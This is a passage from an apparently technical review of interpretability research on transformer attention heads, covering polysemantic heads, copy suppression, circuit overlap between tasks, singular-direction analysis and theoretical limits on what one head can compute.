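None of the ordinary text examples that activated the head most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, with no clusters to suggest separate behaviours. But the features involved differed between kinds of text. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment classification. So the head might be doing one thing, or many things that happen to follow the same template.

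Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix W_K and checked which other features the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked some piece of content as relevant, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. These features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, so the model represents them as different things, but the head's key matrix brings them close together. The same was true of the queries. When they repeated the analysis on the line-width head with a feature for years, the closest features were all about years.

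This contrast is the best reason to think that the answer-selection head performs one general operation while the line-width head does several jobs. But it comes from only a few features, so the answer-selection head still needs a more precise description.

The last of the three heads attends mostly between places, people and teams, and at first the pattern made little sense. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe" it attended to Zambia in a list where every other country was European. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head avoids whatever belongs with the current word. They generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

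The weights are consistent with this account of "same-set suppression". In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47, which lowers the attention score. For cities in other countries, the average is close to zero.

The head's behavior is harder to explain in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having had a laugh. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. But when they tried the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so being a different country explains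 only part of the original 0.87. Other examples of the head's activity don't involve places, and Luger and colleagues regard the behavior they found as one part of what the head does.

The "Ivory" case also shows a weakness in surveys that sort attention patterns by their tokens. Such a survey would have classed this pattern as noise, because nothing about the word "a" suggests Zambia. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) separate attention that depends on the tokens from attention that depends on the passage. They average a head's attention for each pair of tokens over a large body of text, use the averages to predict the head's output in a given passage, and treat any departure from the prediction as a response to that passage. When they ranked heads by the size of this departure, heads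 that earlier work had linked to learning from context were near the top. Attention linking "776" to "1" should show up in the averages, while attention from "Ivory" to "a" should appear as a departure.

### A head with one main role

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small is the best-supported case of a head that mostly does one thing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has one main role across all of the model's training text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

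Part of the evidence comes from the weights. When the head attends to a token, the OV circuit should lower that token's score. For 85% of the vocabulary, the token is among the ten whose scores fall most. The QK circuit should direct attention to whichever word the model is about to predict, and for 96% of the vocabulary, the strongest match for a predicted token is that token itself.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this rule covers, McDougall and colleagues stripped the head down to it. They kept what the head copied from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From this they kept only the part that lowers the token's own score. They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from those of the intact model, and compared this with the shift when they replaced the head's entire direct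 contribution with an average:

effect explained = 1 − (shift with the stripped-down head / shift with the head's contribution averaged out)

The result was 76.9% on average, and 88.1% on the predictions where the head matters most. In a sample from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, 80% fitted the definition of copy suppression.

This one rule explains two earlier findings that had seemed to describe different jobs. When a sentence names John and Mary and stops just before saying whom Mary is giving something to, head 10.7 lowers the score of the correct answer, "John". When a random sequence of tokens repeats, it lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition. In both cases, other heads are already copying the right token from earlier in the text, and head 10.7 counteracts them. Across several model families, heads that do one of these things strongly also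 tend to do the other strongly. McDougall and colleagues conclude that a component can look task-specific when it is following a more general pattern, which Luger and colleagues later suspected was true of the answer-selection head.

The census of GPT-2 Small offers some independent support. Kissane and colleagues found SAE features in layer 10 that lower the scores of words already in the text, and head 10.7 contributed more to these features than any other head.

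The remaining 23% may come from other jobs, or from the same job done in ways the stripped-down version doesn't capture. The percentage also covers only the head's direct effect on the final scores, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. The rule doesn't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

### How broad is a job?

A loose enough rule can make switching between tasks look like one general operation, and loose task categories similarly lower the count of polysemantic heads. Every head would have a single task if the category were "moves information from one position to another", while an ordinary induction head would have hundreds if categories were as narrow as "repeats the word *board* after a word it followed earlier".

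Head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small is a borderline case. All of its top ten features respond to the subject of a passage and raise the scores of related words. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated. Kissane and colleagues note that someone else could reasonably call it a general "context" head with one task.

The choice of categories can greatly change how many heads appear specialized. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open model, on passages from four novels. He sorted attention into twelve categories, such as the previous token, tokens 17 to 64 places back, and earlier copies of the current word. He excluded attention to "sinks", the tokens a head attends to when it has nothing to contribute. Only one head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In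 the median head, the largest category held just 23% of the remaining attention. When he merged the categories into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, all of them in attending to nearby text.

Oskin sorted heads by where they attend, and most of his categories are distances, so neither figure really counts unrelated jobs. A head that always attended from a verb to its subject would be doing one thing, but it would look diffuse because the subject can be two words back or twenty. The copy-suppression head would probably look diffuse too, since the word it suppresses can be anywhere earlier in the text.

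The number of things a head seems to do can also depend on whether we count its attention patterns or the kinds of output it writes. The answer-selection head's OV circuit always copies, and only the way the head chooses what to copy varies. Head 1.4 could be similar. Its output always passes through the same OV matrix, so its three attention patterns may be three ways of choosing the source for a single kind of copying. The ablations can't settle this because they remove the head's whole contribution at once.

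A label can correctly describe two attention heads and still be too broad to predict how they differ. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5, which once seemed redundant. Kissane and colleagues tested them on repeated random sequences, measuring how much attention each head paid to the token that should come next. When only one preceding token matched, head 5.5 gave that token about 0.7 of its attention, while head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. With a longer match, head 5.1 also rose above 0.7. They then took real text with long matches and changed a word so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

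A useful description of a head lets us predict both when it will act and when it will stay inactive. Copy suppression does this fairly well. The head should ignore a word that the model predicts but that hasn't appeared in the text, and a word that has appeared but that the model isn't predicting. Both predictions can be checked on new text. The description "copies whatever the model has marked as relevant" rules out much less, unless someone can identify the marks without first looking at where the head attends.

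Comparing features after multiplication by the head's key matrix, W_K, is a less subjective test. If the features for two tasks then point in nearly the same direction, we have a reason to describe the tasks as one job without relying on an annotator's sense of what belongs together. The answer-selection head looks general by this test. The same comparison could be run on head 5.10 to see whether its unrelated subjects also point in different directions after multiplication by W_K.

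On the evidence so far, some heads do perform unrelated operations. The case is strongest for heads 1.4 and 10.2, because ablating them damages tasks with little in common. The line-width head is the clearest example in a commercial model. The proportion of such heads is much less certain, because the 90% estimate applies to one small model, and nobody knows how many of that model's 118 most mixed heads resemble head 5.10.

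Similar heads appear in translation models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, a 2026 study, looked for heads that attend to particular relations between words, or that improve a translation when researchers strengthen their attention to such a relation. In EuroLLM 1.7B, two heads served different relations, languages and problems of grammar or style. The study calls such heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs share a part that helps with several tasks. That would be a general operation, but a head with a different output for each task could produce the same improvements. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to compare the head's outputs on different tasks.

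## When two tasks use the same head, does it do the same thing in both?

Another way to study shared heads is to find the circuit for each of two tasks separately, then check which heads appear in both. A head could appear in both because it performs one general operation or because it does something different in each task, so the most informative studies also test what the shared heads do.

### Names and colours

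The best-known comparison is in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). It covers two tasks that look quite different, both performed by GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. In indirect object identification, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school, followed by "Robert gave a ring to", and should predict "Matthew". In the coloured-objects task, the prompt gives one solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is.

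The model always prefers the right name, but it gets only 49.6% of the colour questions right. It always answers with one of the three colours in the question, so guessing randomly among them would get 33% right.

Merullo and colleagues found the circuits using path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect the rest of the model only along a chosen route, such as directly to the final scores or through the queries of certain later heads. They started with the heads that most affect the final scores, then looked for the heads that most affect those, and kept working backwards in the same way.

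| Step | Name task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Early heads respond to the second "Robert" | Largely the same heads respond to the second "pencil" |
| Guide the copying | Three "inhibition" heads mark "Robert" as a name to avoid | Three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | "Mover" heads attend to "Matthew" and raise its score | Largely the same heads attend to the colours and raise the score of "blue" |
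| Lower a wrong answer | A "negative mover" head lowers the score of "Robert" | The same head has almost no effect |

Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each step. The two circuits contain 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, which are only in the name circuit, and the three content gatherers, which are only in the colour circuit.

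Other tasks overlap much less with these two. In one, the model has to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year. The circuit for this task has 18 components, of which three also appear in the name circuit and four in the colour circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital has 16 components and shares four with both, all of them mover heads.

### Repairing the colour circuit

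The three inhibition heads are active on the colour questions, but they attend to all three colours, including the right one, so their output doesn't help the mover heads select it. Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they redirected only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they redirected only the negative mover head.

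The researchers had to know the right answer to redirect the heads, so this tests what the heads do and is not a way to improve the model. The gain from the negative mover head is unsurprising, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The gain from the inhibition heads is more informative because it depends largely on how later heads respond. In the name task, inhibition heads mark tokens and make the mover heads attend less to them. The same happened with colours. The mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

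The rule came from sentences about names, and it correctly predicted how the same inhibition heads would affect later heads in questions about colours. This is good evidence that the inhibition heads perform the same general operation in both tasks, since otherwise there would be no reason to expect their output to have the same effect. The mover heads also seem to do the same thing in both tasks, copying whichever candidate they attend to most.

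However, the experiment set the heads' attention by hand, so it tested only what they write, not what determines where they attend. In the name task, the inhibition heads attend to a name because it occurs twice, but in the colour task they attended to colours that occurred only once. Nobody has yet stated a general rule that predicts both patterns.

The overlap also shrinks in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, of the name task's top ten heads in GPT-2 XL, four acted as mover heads on both tasks and one as a negative mover on both. A larger model may have more heads that can perform the same operation, so two tasks can use that operation through different heads.

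### Continuing a sequence

We would expect similar tasks to share heads. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) examines three very similar tasks, in which GPT-2 Small continues a sequence of numerals, number words or months. The items are spread through ordinary text, such as statements that one person was born in February, the next in March and the next in April.

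For each task, Lan and colleagues removed components one at a time for as long as the rest kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average over prompts that had the same wording but a scrambled sequence. The circuit left for each task contained heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. The table shows how much performance dropped when they also removed one of these heads.

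| Head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | Links neighbouring items in a sequence | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | Carries this information to the last token | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | Attends to the latest item and promotes the next one | 35% | 28% | 43% |

The attention patterns suggest that the heads do the same thing in each task. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, head 4.4 attended from month to month but not from numeral to numeral. Both results fit the rule "link neighbouring items that are in sequence". Head 9.1's role is less certain. It behaves like the successor head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", but the right answer usually emerges only after the MLP in the same layer, so the head may just reinforce that answer.

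Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B, a larger open model. When they ablated all the attention heads in one of its sequence circuits, the model failed on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when they ablated random heads. They take this as a sign that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But each full circuit has 80 to 100 components, and some of its heads may be necessary for almost any prompt. The comparison with random heads can't rule this out. Testing the same ablation on a task that involves no numbers or sequences would be more informative.

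### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two sets of heads from the same model will usually have some members in common even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model has N heads, one circuit has m of them and another has n. If the second circuit were a random selection, each of its heads would have a probability of m/N of also being in the first. The expected overlap is therefore

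expected number in common = m × n / N

The name circuit has 29 heads, the colour circuit has 28, and they share 25. If each circuit's heads were picked at random from the model's 384, we would expect about 2 in common (29 × 28 / 384), so chance is not a plausible explanation for the overlap.

This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to be chosen, which is unrealistic because some heads do basic work that many prompts require. If both circuits came at random from a pool of only 32 such heads, the expected overlap would be 29 × 28 / 32, or about 25, which is what Merullo and colleagues found. We can't tell from the count alone whether the two tasks share a method or just both use heads that many prompts require. The low overlap with the task about years is some evidence against the second explanation, and the repair experiment is much stronger evidence.

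Overlap also depends on how many heads researchers include in each circuit. If each of two circuits contained a random half of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads, they would share 96 heads on average (192 × 192 / 384), or half of each circuit. The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 25 shared heads make up 78% of the two circuits combined, 86% of the name circuit and 89% of the colour circuit.

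The measured overlap also depends on how researchers select the heads. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* compared the heads involved in choosing the right gender in different languages in the translation models. The overlap between languages was high for heads selected by how much they attend to the relevant words, but much lower for heads selected by how much strengthening that attention improved the translation.

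### A common core behind different lists

The opposite mistake is to conclude that tasks use separate mechanisms because searches find different heads for them. Language models tend to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones, a tendency known as contextual entrainment. For example, a model is more likely to continue "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt begins with "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Earlier work identified heads whose ablation reduces this effect and described them as largely specific to one relation, such as that between countries and capitals.

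Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. They used 19 relations from four families. For each relation, they searched for the 80 heads whose ablation did the most to restore the right answer's lead over the distracting one. They also searched on a mixture of all the relations.

On average, the set for a single relation had 32.8 heads in common with the mixed set, while chance would give 80 × 80 / 1,024 = 6.25. Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set appeared in at least one of the single-relation sets. That sounds more impressive than it is, because there were 19 such sets. If all of them were random, we would still expect to find about 63 of the 80:

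80 × [1 − (1 − 80/1,024)¹⁹] ≈ 63

The average overlap is better evidence, although some overlap is expected because the mixed search used the same relations. A more direct test is to ablate the heads found for one relation and measure the effect on others. This improved the right answer's lead by 4.7 points on the original relation, 3.2 on other relations in the same family and 2.8 on relations in different families. Ablating random heads did not improve it.

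Zheng and Shi then ranked heads by how many of the single-relation searches selected them. Ablating the 80 most frequently selected heads more than reversed the damage done by the distracting sentence, while ablating 80 rarely selected heads reversed only 8% of it. They conclude that the list of heads from each search combines a common core with heads that matter more for particular relations. They found the same pattern in two other open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

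Some of the more specialised heads also seem to help the model recall facts. On factual prompts without a distracting sentence, the intact model ranked the right answer among its top three words 82.9% of the time. Ablating the mixed set left this almost unchanged, at 84.1%, but ablating the set for capitals reduced it to 72.2%. The search on capitals apparently picked up these heads as well as heads that copy from the prompt.

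The common core may perform a general operation, such as copying the answer from an earlier sentence of the same form. But these experiments ablated up to 80 heads together, so they do not show what any single head does.

### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, question what the 78% figure means. A component may belong to two circuits because the tasks share a method, or because the model can't do anything well without it. Li and Subramani compared six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

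If a circuit is specific to a task, ablating it should damage that task more than ablating another task's circuit does. Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, using two automated methods. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. When they built the circuits from individual neurons instead, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

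Much of this overlap between tasks comes from the size of the units being compared. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a layer while using different neurons within it. Comparing individual neurons is also difficult, because the important ones varied so much between examples that few recurred throughout a task.

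The criticism applies less to Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads and went on to test what those heads do, than to studies that report only a percentage. Li and Subramani calculated overlap the same way as the 78% figure, dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average when the same method found both, but circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average when different methods found them. So the choice of method can affect the result more than the choice of task.

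A better comparison tests whether one task's circuit can perform the other task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this with GPT-2 Small. They ran a circuit normally but replaced the activations on every connection outside it with those from a prompt that has a different answer. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is enough for that task.

Two of the study's tasks were naming the country that a capital belongs to and naming the category that something belongs to, such as gems for diamonds. The circuits for these tasks shared 58% of their heads and MLPs. The category circuit recovered 61% as much of the model's performance on the capitals task as that task's own circuit did, but the capitals circuit recovered only 20% as much on the category task as the category circuit did. This is probably because the category circuit is much larger.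 An overlap percentage can't show this difference because overlap is the same in both directions.

Hanna and colleagues found that overlap predicts transfer, meaning whether one task's circuit can support another task, when the overlap is close to zero or nearly complete. It predicts little in between, partly because some connections matter far more than others. A few essential connections may also let a circuit support another task even when the overlap is small. For this reason, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures both transfer and overlap when comparing language and arithmetic tasks.

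### Helping one task and opposing another

A head that matters to two tasks may help with one and hinder the other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that respond to the worked examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is greater than 7", and a fifth pair for the model to label. Wang tested two families of rules on three models from the open Pythia series, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

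Wang calls heads that push the model towards the correct label "writers" and heads that push it away "cancellers". Ablating the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. But before ablation, the models were right only 55–61% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

The strongest canceller in the smallest model, head 4 in layer 11 (L11.H4), opposed the correct label in both rule families. Wang then gave the model a different task, in which the examples paired words with their opposites. Ablating L11.H4 on this task lowered the correct word's score by 0.069, so the head was supporting the answer. The effect is real but small, reducing the word's odds by about 7%. When the task was to name capitals, ablating the head made almost no difference.

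Ablating a group of six cancellers that includes L11.H4 had a much larger effect. It lowered the score of the correct opposite by 1.56, which reduces its odds to about a fifth of what they were. L11.H4 is probably not the main reason, because ablating only three of the six, a group from the other rule family that also includes L11.H4, had no clear effect on opposites. The large effect therefore depends on the remaining three heads, either alone or in combination with the others.

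Wang measured the rule tasks by the correct label's lead over the wrong one, but measured opposites and capitals by the correct word's score alone. A head that raised every word's score by the same amount would appear to support the answer on the second measure and have no effect on the first. The change in sign would be more convincing if Wang had used the same measure for both kinds of task.

Even if a head really helps one task and hurts another, it may be doing the same thing in both. The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small follows one rule throughout. It lowers the score of a repeated word, which helps when that word is wrong and hurts when it is right. L11.H4 might also follow a single rule, since nearly all of its effect against the correct label comes from the example labels it attends to. To find out, researchers would need to compare what the head writes in the two tasks, not only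 whether it helps.

An ablation test can also miss heads whose effects cancel out. In the smallest model, on one rule family, ablating the eight writers reduced the correct label's lead by 0.25, and ablating the six cancellers increased it by 0.29. Ablating all 14 together changed it by only 0.002, so that test alone would suggest that none of them mattered. Ranking heads by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, can also make comparisons between rule families misleading. Across the three models, Wang's lists of the top 20 heads included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers for one rule family. For the other family, they included 16 of the 27 writers and only 1 of the 13 cancellers. Comparing these lists would mostly compare heads that oppose the answer in one family with heads that support it in the other.

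## How can one head carry several results without mixing them up?

A head can write "judge" and "Graz" into the residual stream in different directions. How cleanly a later component can read one without the other depends on the angle between those directions.

### Room for several directions

A head's output is a linear combination of the columns of W_O, which has one column for each of the head's d dimensions. Everything the head writes therefore lies in a subspace of at most d dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, d is 64 and the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

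Suppose that a head writes one result with strength 3 along a direction u and another with strength 5 along a direction v, where both vectors have length 1:

output = 3u + 5v

A later part that reads along u computes the dot product of u with this output:

u · output = 3 (u · u) + 5 (u · v) = 3 + 5 × (cosine between u and v)

At right angles, the reading is exactly 3. At a cosine of 0.2, some of the other result leaks in.

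| Cosine | What the head writes | Reading along u | Reading along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3u + 5v | 3 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3u + 5v | 4 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 5v only | 1 | 5 |

The last row is the most troublesome, because a later part reads a weak signal for a result that isn't there.

A later part can avoid this leak by reading along a slightly different direction, r = (u − 0.2v) / 0.96. The dot product of r with u is 1 and with v is 0, so the reading is exactly 3. However, r is about 2% longer than u, which amplifies any noise in the stream by the same amount. If the cosine between u and v were 0.9, like that between the two borrow directions in the arithmetic model, this correction would more than double the noise.

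The correction works for up to as many results as the head has dimensions, provided that no direction is a combination of the others, but it fails with more. For example, three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane add up to zero, so equal amounts of all three cancel out. A head could still use this arrangement, which would be a case of superposition, if the three results rarely occurred together.

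Luger and colleagues use this geometry to argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. The head can write unrelated results in different directions, so later parts of the model can separate them using this head's output alone. A neuron's output, however, lies along a single line. If a neuron fires for both cities and dates, later parts need other neurons to distinguish the two, which is superposition by definition.

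The argument shows only what a head can do. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head uses superposition. Its outputs form separate clusters, as we would expect if it wrote its three behaviours in separate directions. But we can't tell from one head's output whether other heads carry part of each behaviour.

Even when a head writes its results in separate directions, they can also mix with the outputs of other components that write to the same stream. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small have a total of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions, enough to fill the whole stream, and the model has 12 such layers. The heads' subspaces have to overlap, so a component that reads along u may pick up traces of other heads' outputs even when u and v are at right angles.

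A head that writes in many directions does not necessarily perform many tasks. A head that copies whatever word it attends to needs many directions for that one task, and Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head is like this. They think most attention behaviours might need only two to six dimensions each. If so, a 64-dimensional head would have room for between 10 and 32 of them.

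### Splitting a head into directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate roles inside the heads of GPT-2 Small. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an OV circuit, each part measures how far the input extends along u_k, multiplies this by a strength σ_k and writes the result along v_k. For a QK circuit, each part adds one term to the attention score between positions i and j:

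score = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

The u's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. Each QK circuit in GPT-2 Small has 64 such parts. Each OV circuit has 65, because the calculation includes the head's constant (bias) terms.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for the parts a task needs by multiplying each σ_k by a "mask" between 0 and 1. They trained only the masks, keeping the model's weights fixed. The training penalised the sum of the masks and any change in the model's predictions, so a part kept a high mask only if the predictions depended on it. Where a mask shut off part of an OV circuit or MLP, they substituted activations from a prompt with a different answer, as in activation patching.

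| Task | Directions removed | Exact match | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who receives something | 91% | 77% | 79% → 70% |
| Completing a later year | 95% | 33% | Not given |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 86% | 77% → 75% |

The cuts do little harm to performance on the pronoun task, but they lower accuracy on the names task by 9 points. The exact-match score on the years task is low, though exact match is a harsh measure here because many different years are correct.

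Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, a mover head that copies the right name in sentences like the one about Matthew and Robert. They assigned the following roles to three of its directions.

| Direction | Mask | Proposed role | Contribution to the attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.53 | Detects the start of the text | 20–25 times larger for the first token than for later ones |
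| S7 | 0.64 | Separates people from actions | Averages +3.52 for names and −4.44 for verbs |
| S28 | 0.97 | Marks names | 5.22 for "Kevin" at first mention, 2.07 at second, 0.50 for "the" |

They conclude that the head multiplexes several independent computations. But S1, S7 and S28 all belong to the QK circuit, so they contribute to a single attention score. If S7 adds 2.87 to the score for "Jerry" and S28 adds 5.68, only the total of 8.55 affects the head's attention, and no later part of the model can recover the two terms. All three directions influence where the head attends, but the head doesn't write them into the residual stream as separate results.

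We would also expect them in a head with only one task. A head that copies names, for example, has to attend to names and not to verbs. S1 probably reflects the use of the first token as an attention sink. Ahmad and colleagues found similar directions in heads 9.9 and 10.0.

The labels fit only loosely. For example, S28 gives "and" a value between 2.92 and 3.85, more than it gives the second "Kevin". All three labels come from patterns of scores on prompts for the names task. Nobody removed one of the directions on its own to check whether the head's attention changed as its label implies. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match meaningful roles.

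One reason to doubt that assumption is that SVD always returns directions at right angles, even when the head's jobs are not at right angles. If a head writes the earlier u and v, which have a cosine of 0.2, with equal strength in response to two unrelated inputs, SVD returns the directions of their sum and difference, with strengths of 1.10 and 0.89. Each singular direction is therefore an equal mixture of the two jobs. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) argues that a head is more likely to represent each thing it attends to with a few singular directions together than with a separate direction for each. This would also let the head recognise more things than it has dimensions.

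The study's causal evidence comes from OV circuits in other heads. On prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", several heads write along directions that raise the scores of "he" and "his", or of "she" and "her". Ahmad and colleagues replaced the strength of each direction with its average for the opposite gender. This changed "he" to "she" in 83.5% of cases, but "she" to "he" in only 4.7%. When they also doubled the directions' strength, the figures rose to 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength both were 100%. The directions affect the choice of pronoun, but complete control requires stronger signals than the heads normally produce.

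Two of these heads, 9.7 and 11.8, also have a direction that raises "they" and "their". These heads therefore have separate output directions for gender and number, which is closer to parallel outputs than anything in head 9.6. However, the two tasks are related, since both concern pronouns, and the intervention tested only gender.

The strongest direction in head 11.7 had almost the same average activation in prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), and its mask was close to zero. An analyst who looked only at the weights would probably mislabel it as a gender signal, because it raises "herself" and "her".

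### One set of attention weights

A head collects all its information with one set of attention weights, and separate output directions help only after that. Suppose a head gives "judge" a weight of 0.6 and "Graz" 0.4, and its OV circuit writes information about jobs and places in different directions. Later parts of the model can read both results, but more attention to one word leaves less for the other.

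A head can also rank its targets. If one token scores 10 and another scores 7, softmax gives the higher-scoring token about 95% of the attention they share. When the higher-scoring token is absent, the other one receives most of the attention. This would be a simple way for a head to switch between tasks, though Luger and colleagues don't know how often real heads use it.

Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, prove what can be lost by sharing one set of weights. They consider a single attention layer with a fixed query. Each head outputs a weighted average of the value vectors for n inputs, and a simple readout computes the answer from it. The weights and value vectors depend on the inputs but not on their order.

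In one scenario, the readouts are linear and must find both the smallest and the largest number in a list such as 2, 5, 9. A head that attends far more to small numbers outputs nearly the value vector for 2, which makes the smallest number easy to read. The largest number is easy to read with the opposite preference. One head can't have both preferences, so it would need value vectors distinctive enough to detect even at low weights. For whole numbers from 1 to M, Hsu and Xu prove that a single head can always get both answers right only if

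d (1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min(⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋)

Here d is the number of entries in a value vector, p is the number of binary places in each entry, and ℓ is the maximum length of a value vector. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The left side is roughly the number of bits needed to store one value vector.

The proof relies on a classical theorem about sequences. Whatever weights the head gives the M numbers, about √M of them have weights that either never fall or never rise as the numbers get larger. If the weights never fall, attention gives the smallest of these numbers no advantage, and if they never rise, it gives the largest no advantage. Either way, one of the tasks has to rely on distinctive value vectors for all of those √M numbers.

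Two heads avoid the problem because each can have its own preference. For a list of about two million numbers between 1 and a trillion, a single head would need about a million bits per value vector. With two heads, each value vector needs only 222 entries, each 1 or −1.

The bound is much less restrictive for shorter lists. For 201 numbers between 1 and 10,000, it requires only 100 bits. A 64-dimensional head that uses 16-bit numbers has about 1,000 bits, so the bound would rule out such a head only for lists of more than about 2,000 numbers, drawn from a range of more than a million.

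Hsu and Xu's other scenario asks whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. The layer adds the outputs of H heads, and the readout is the sign of a polynomial of degree D. A readout of degree 1 is linear, while one of higher degree can also multiply entries of the output together. The layer can solve the task only if

D × H ≥ n

They also show how to build a layer that works for every D and H that satisfy this condition. With 12 bits, for example, a linear readout needs 12 heads, a readout of degree 4 needs three, and a readout of degree 12 needs one. Using larger value vectors doesn't reduce the number of heads needed.

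The reason is easiest to see with two bits, one head and a linear readout. If both bits are 0, the head outputs the value vector v₀, and if both are 1, it outputs v₁. If the bits differ, it outputs a weighted average, which lies on the line between v₀ and v₁. To distinguish differing bits from matching ones, the readout would have to separate this average from both v₀ and v₁, which no single linear cut can do.

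This bound limits how complicated a function the heads and the readout can compute together, not how many tasks a head can serve. A more complicated readout can make up for having fewer heads. Even the two-bit head can serve two tasks. If it attends equally to both bits and outputs their average, the result is 0, 0.5 or 1. From this one output, a readout with a cutoff at 0.25 determines whether at least one bit is 1, and a readout with a cutoff at 0.75 determines whether both are.

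Real transformers differ from this setting in that they have many layers, encode the order of the tokens, and have MLPs that provide nonlinear readouts. Hsu and Xu don't know whether their bound for the smallest and largest numbers still holds with a nonlinear readout. For real transformers, their results suggest only that extra room in the output may not help when two tasks need opposite patterns of attention.

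### Results that depend on several heads

Just as one head can carry several results, several heads can carry one result between them. A single head that attends to "keep" can't indicate whether "mind" or "bay" should follow. Two heads can solve this together, and they can even handle a third phrase, "keep … under wraps". Suppose that each head changes the scores as follows when it attends to "keep":

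| | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Head B | −2 | +2 | +1 |

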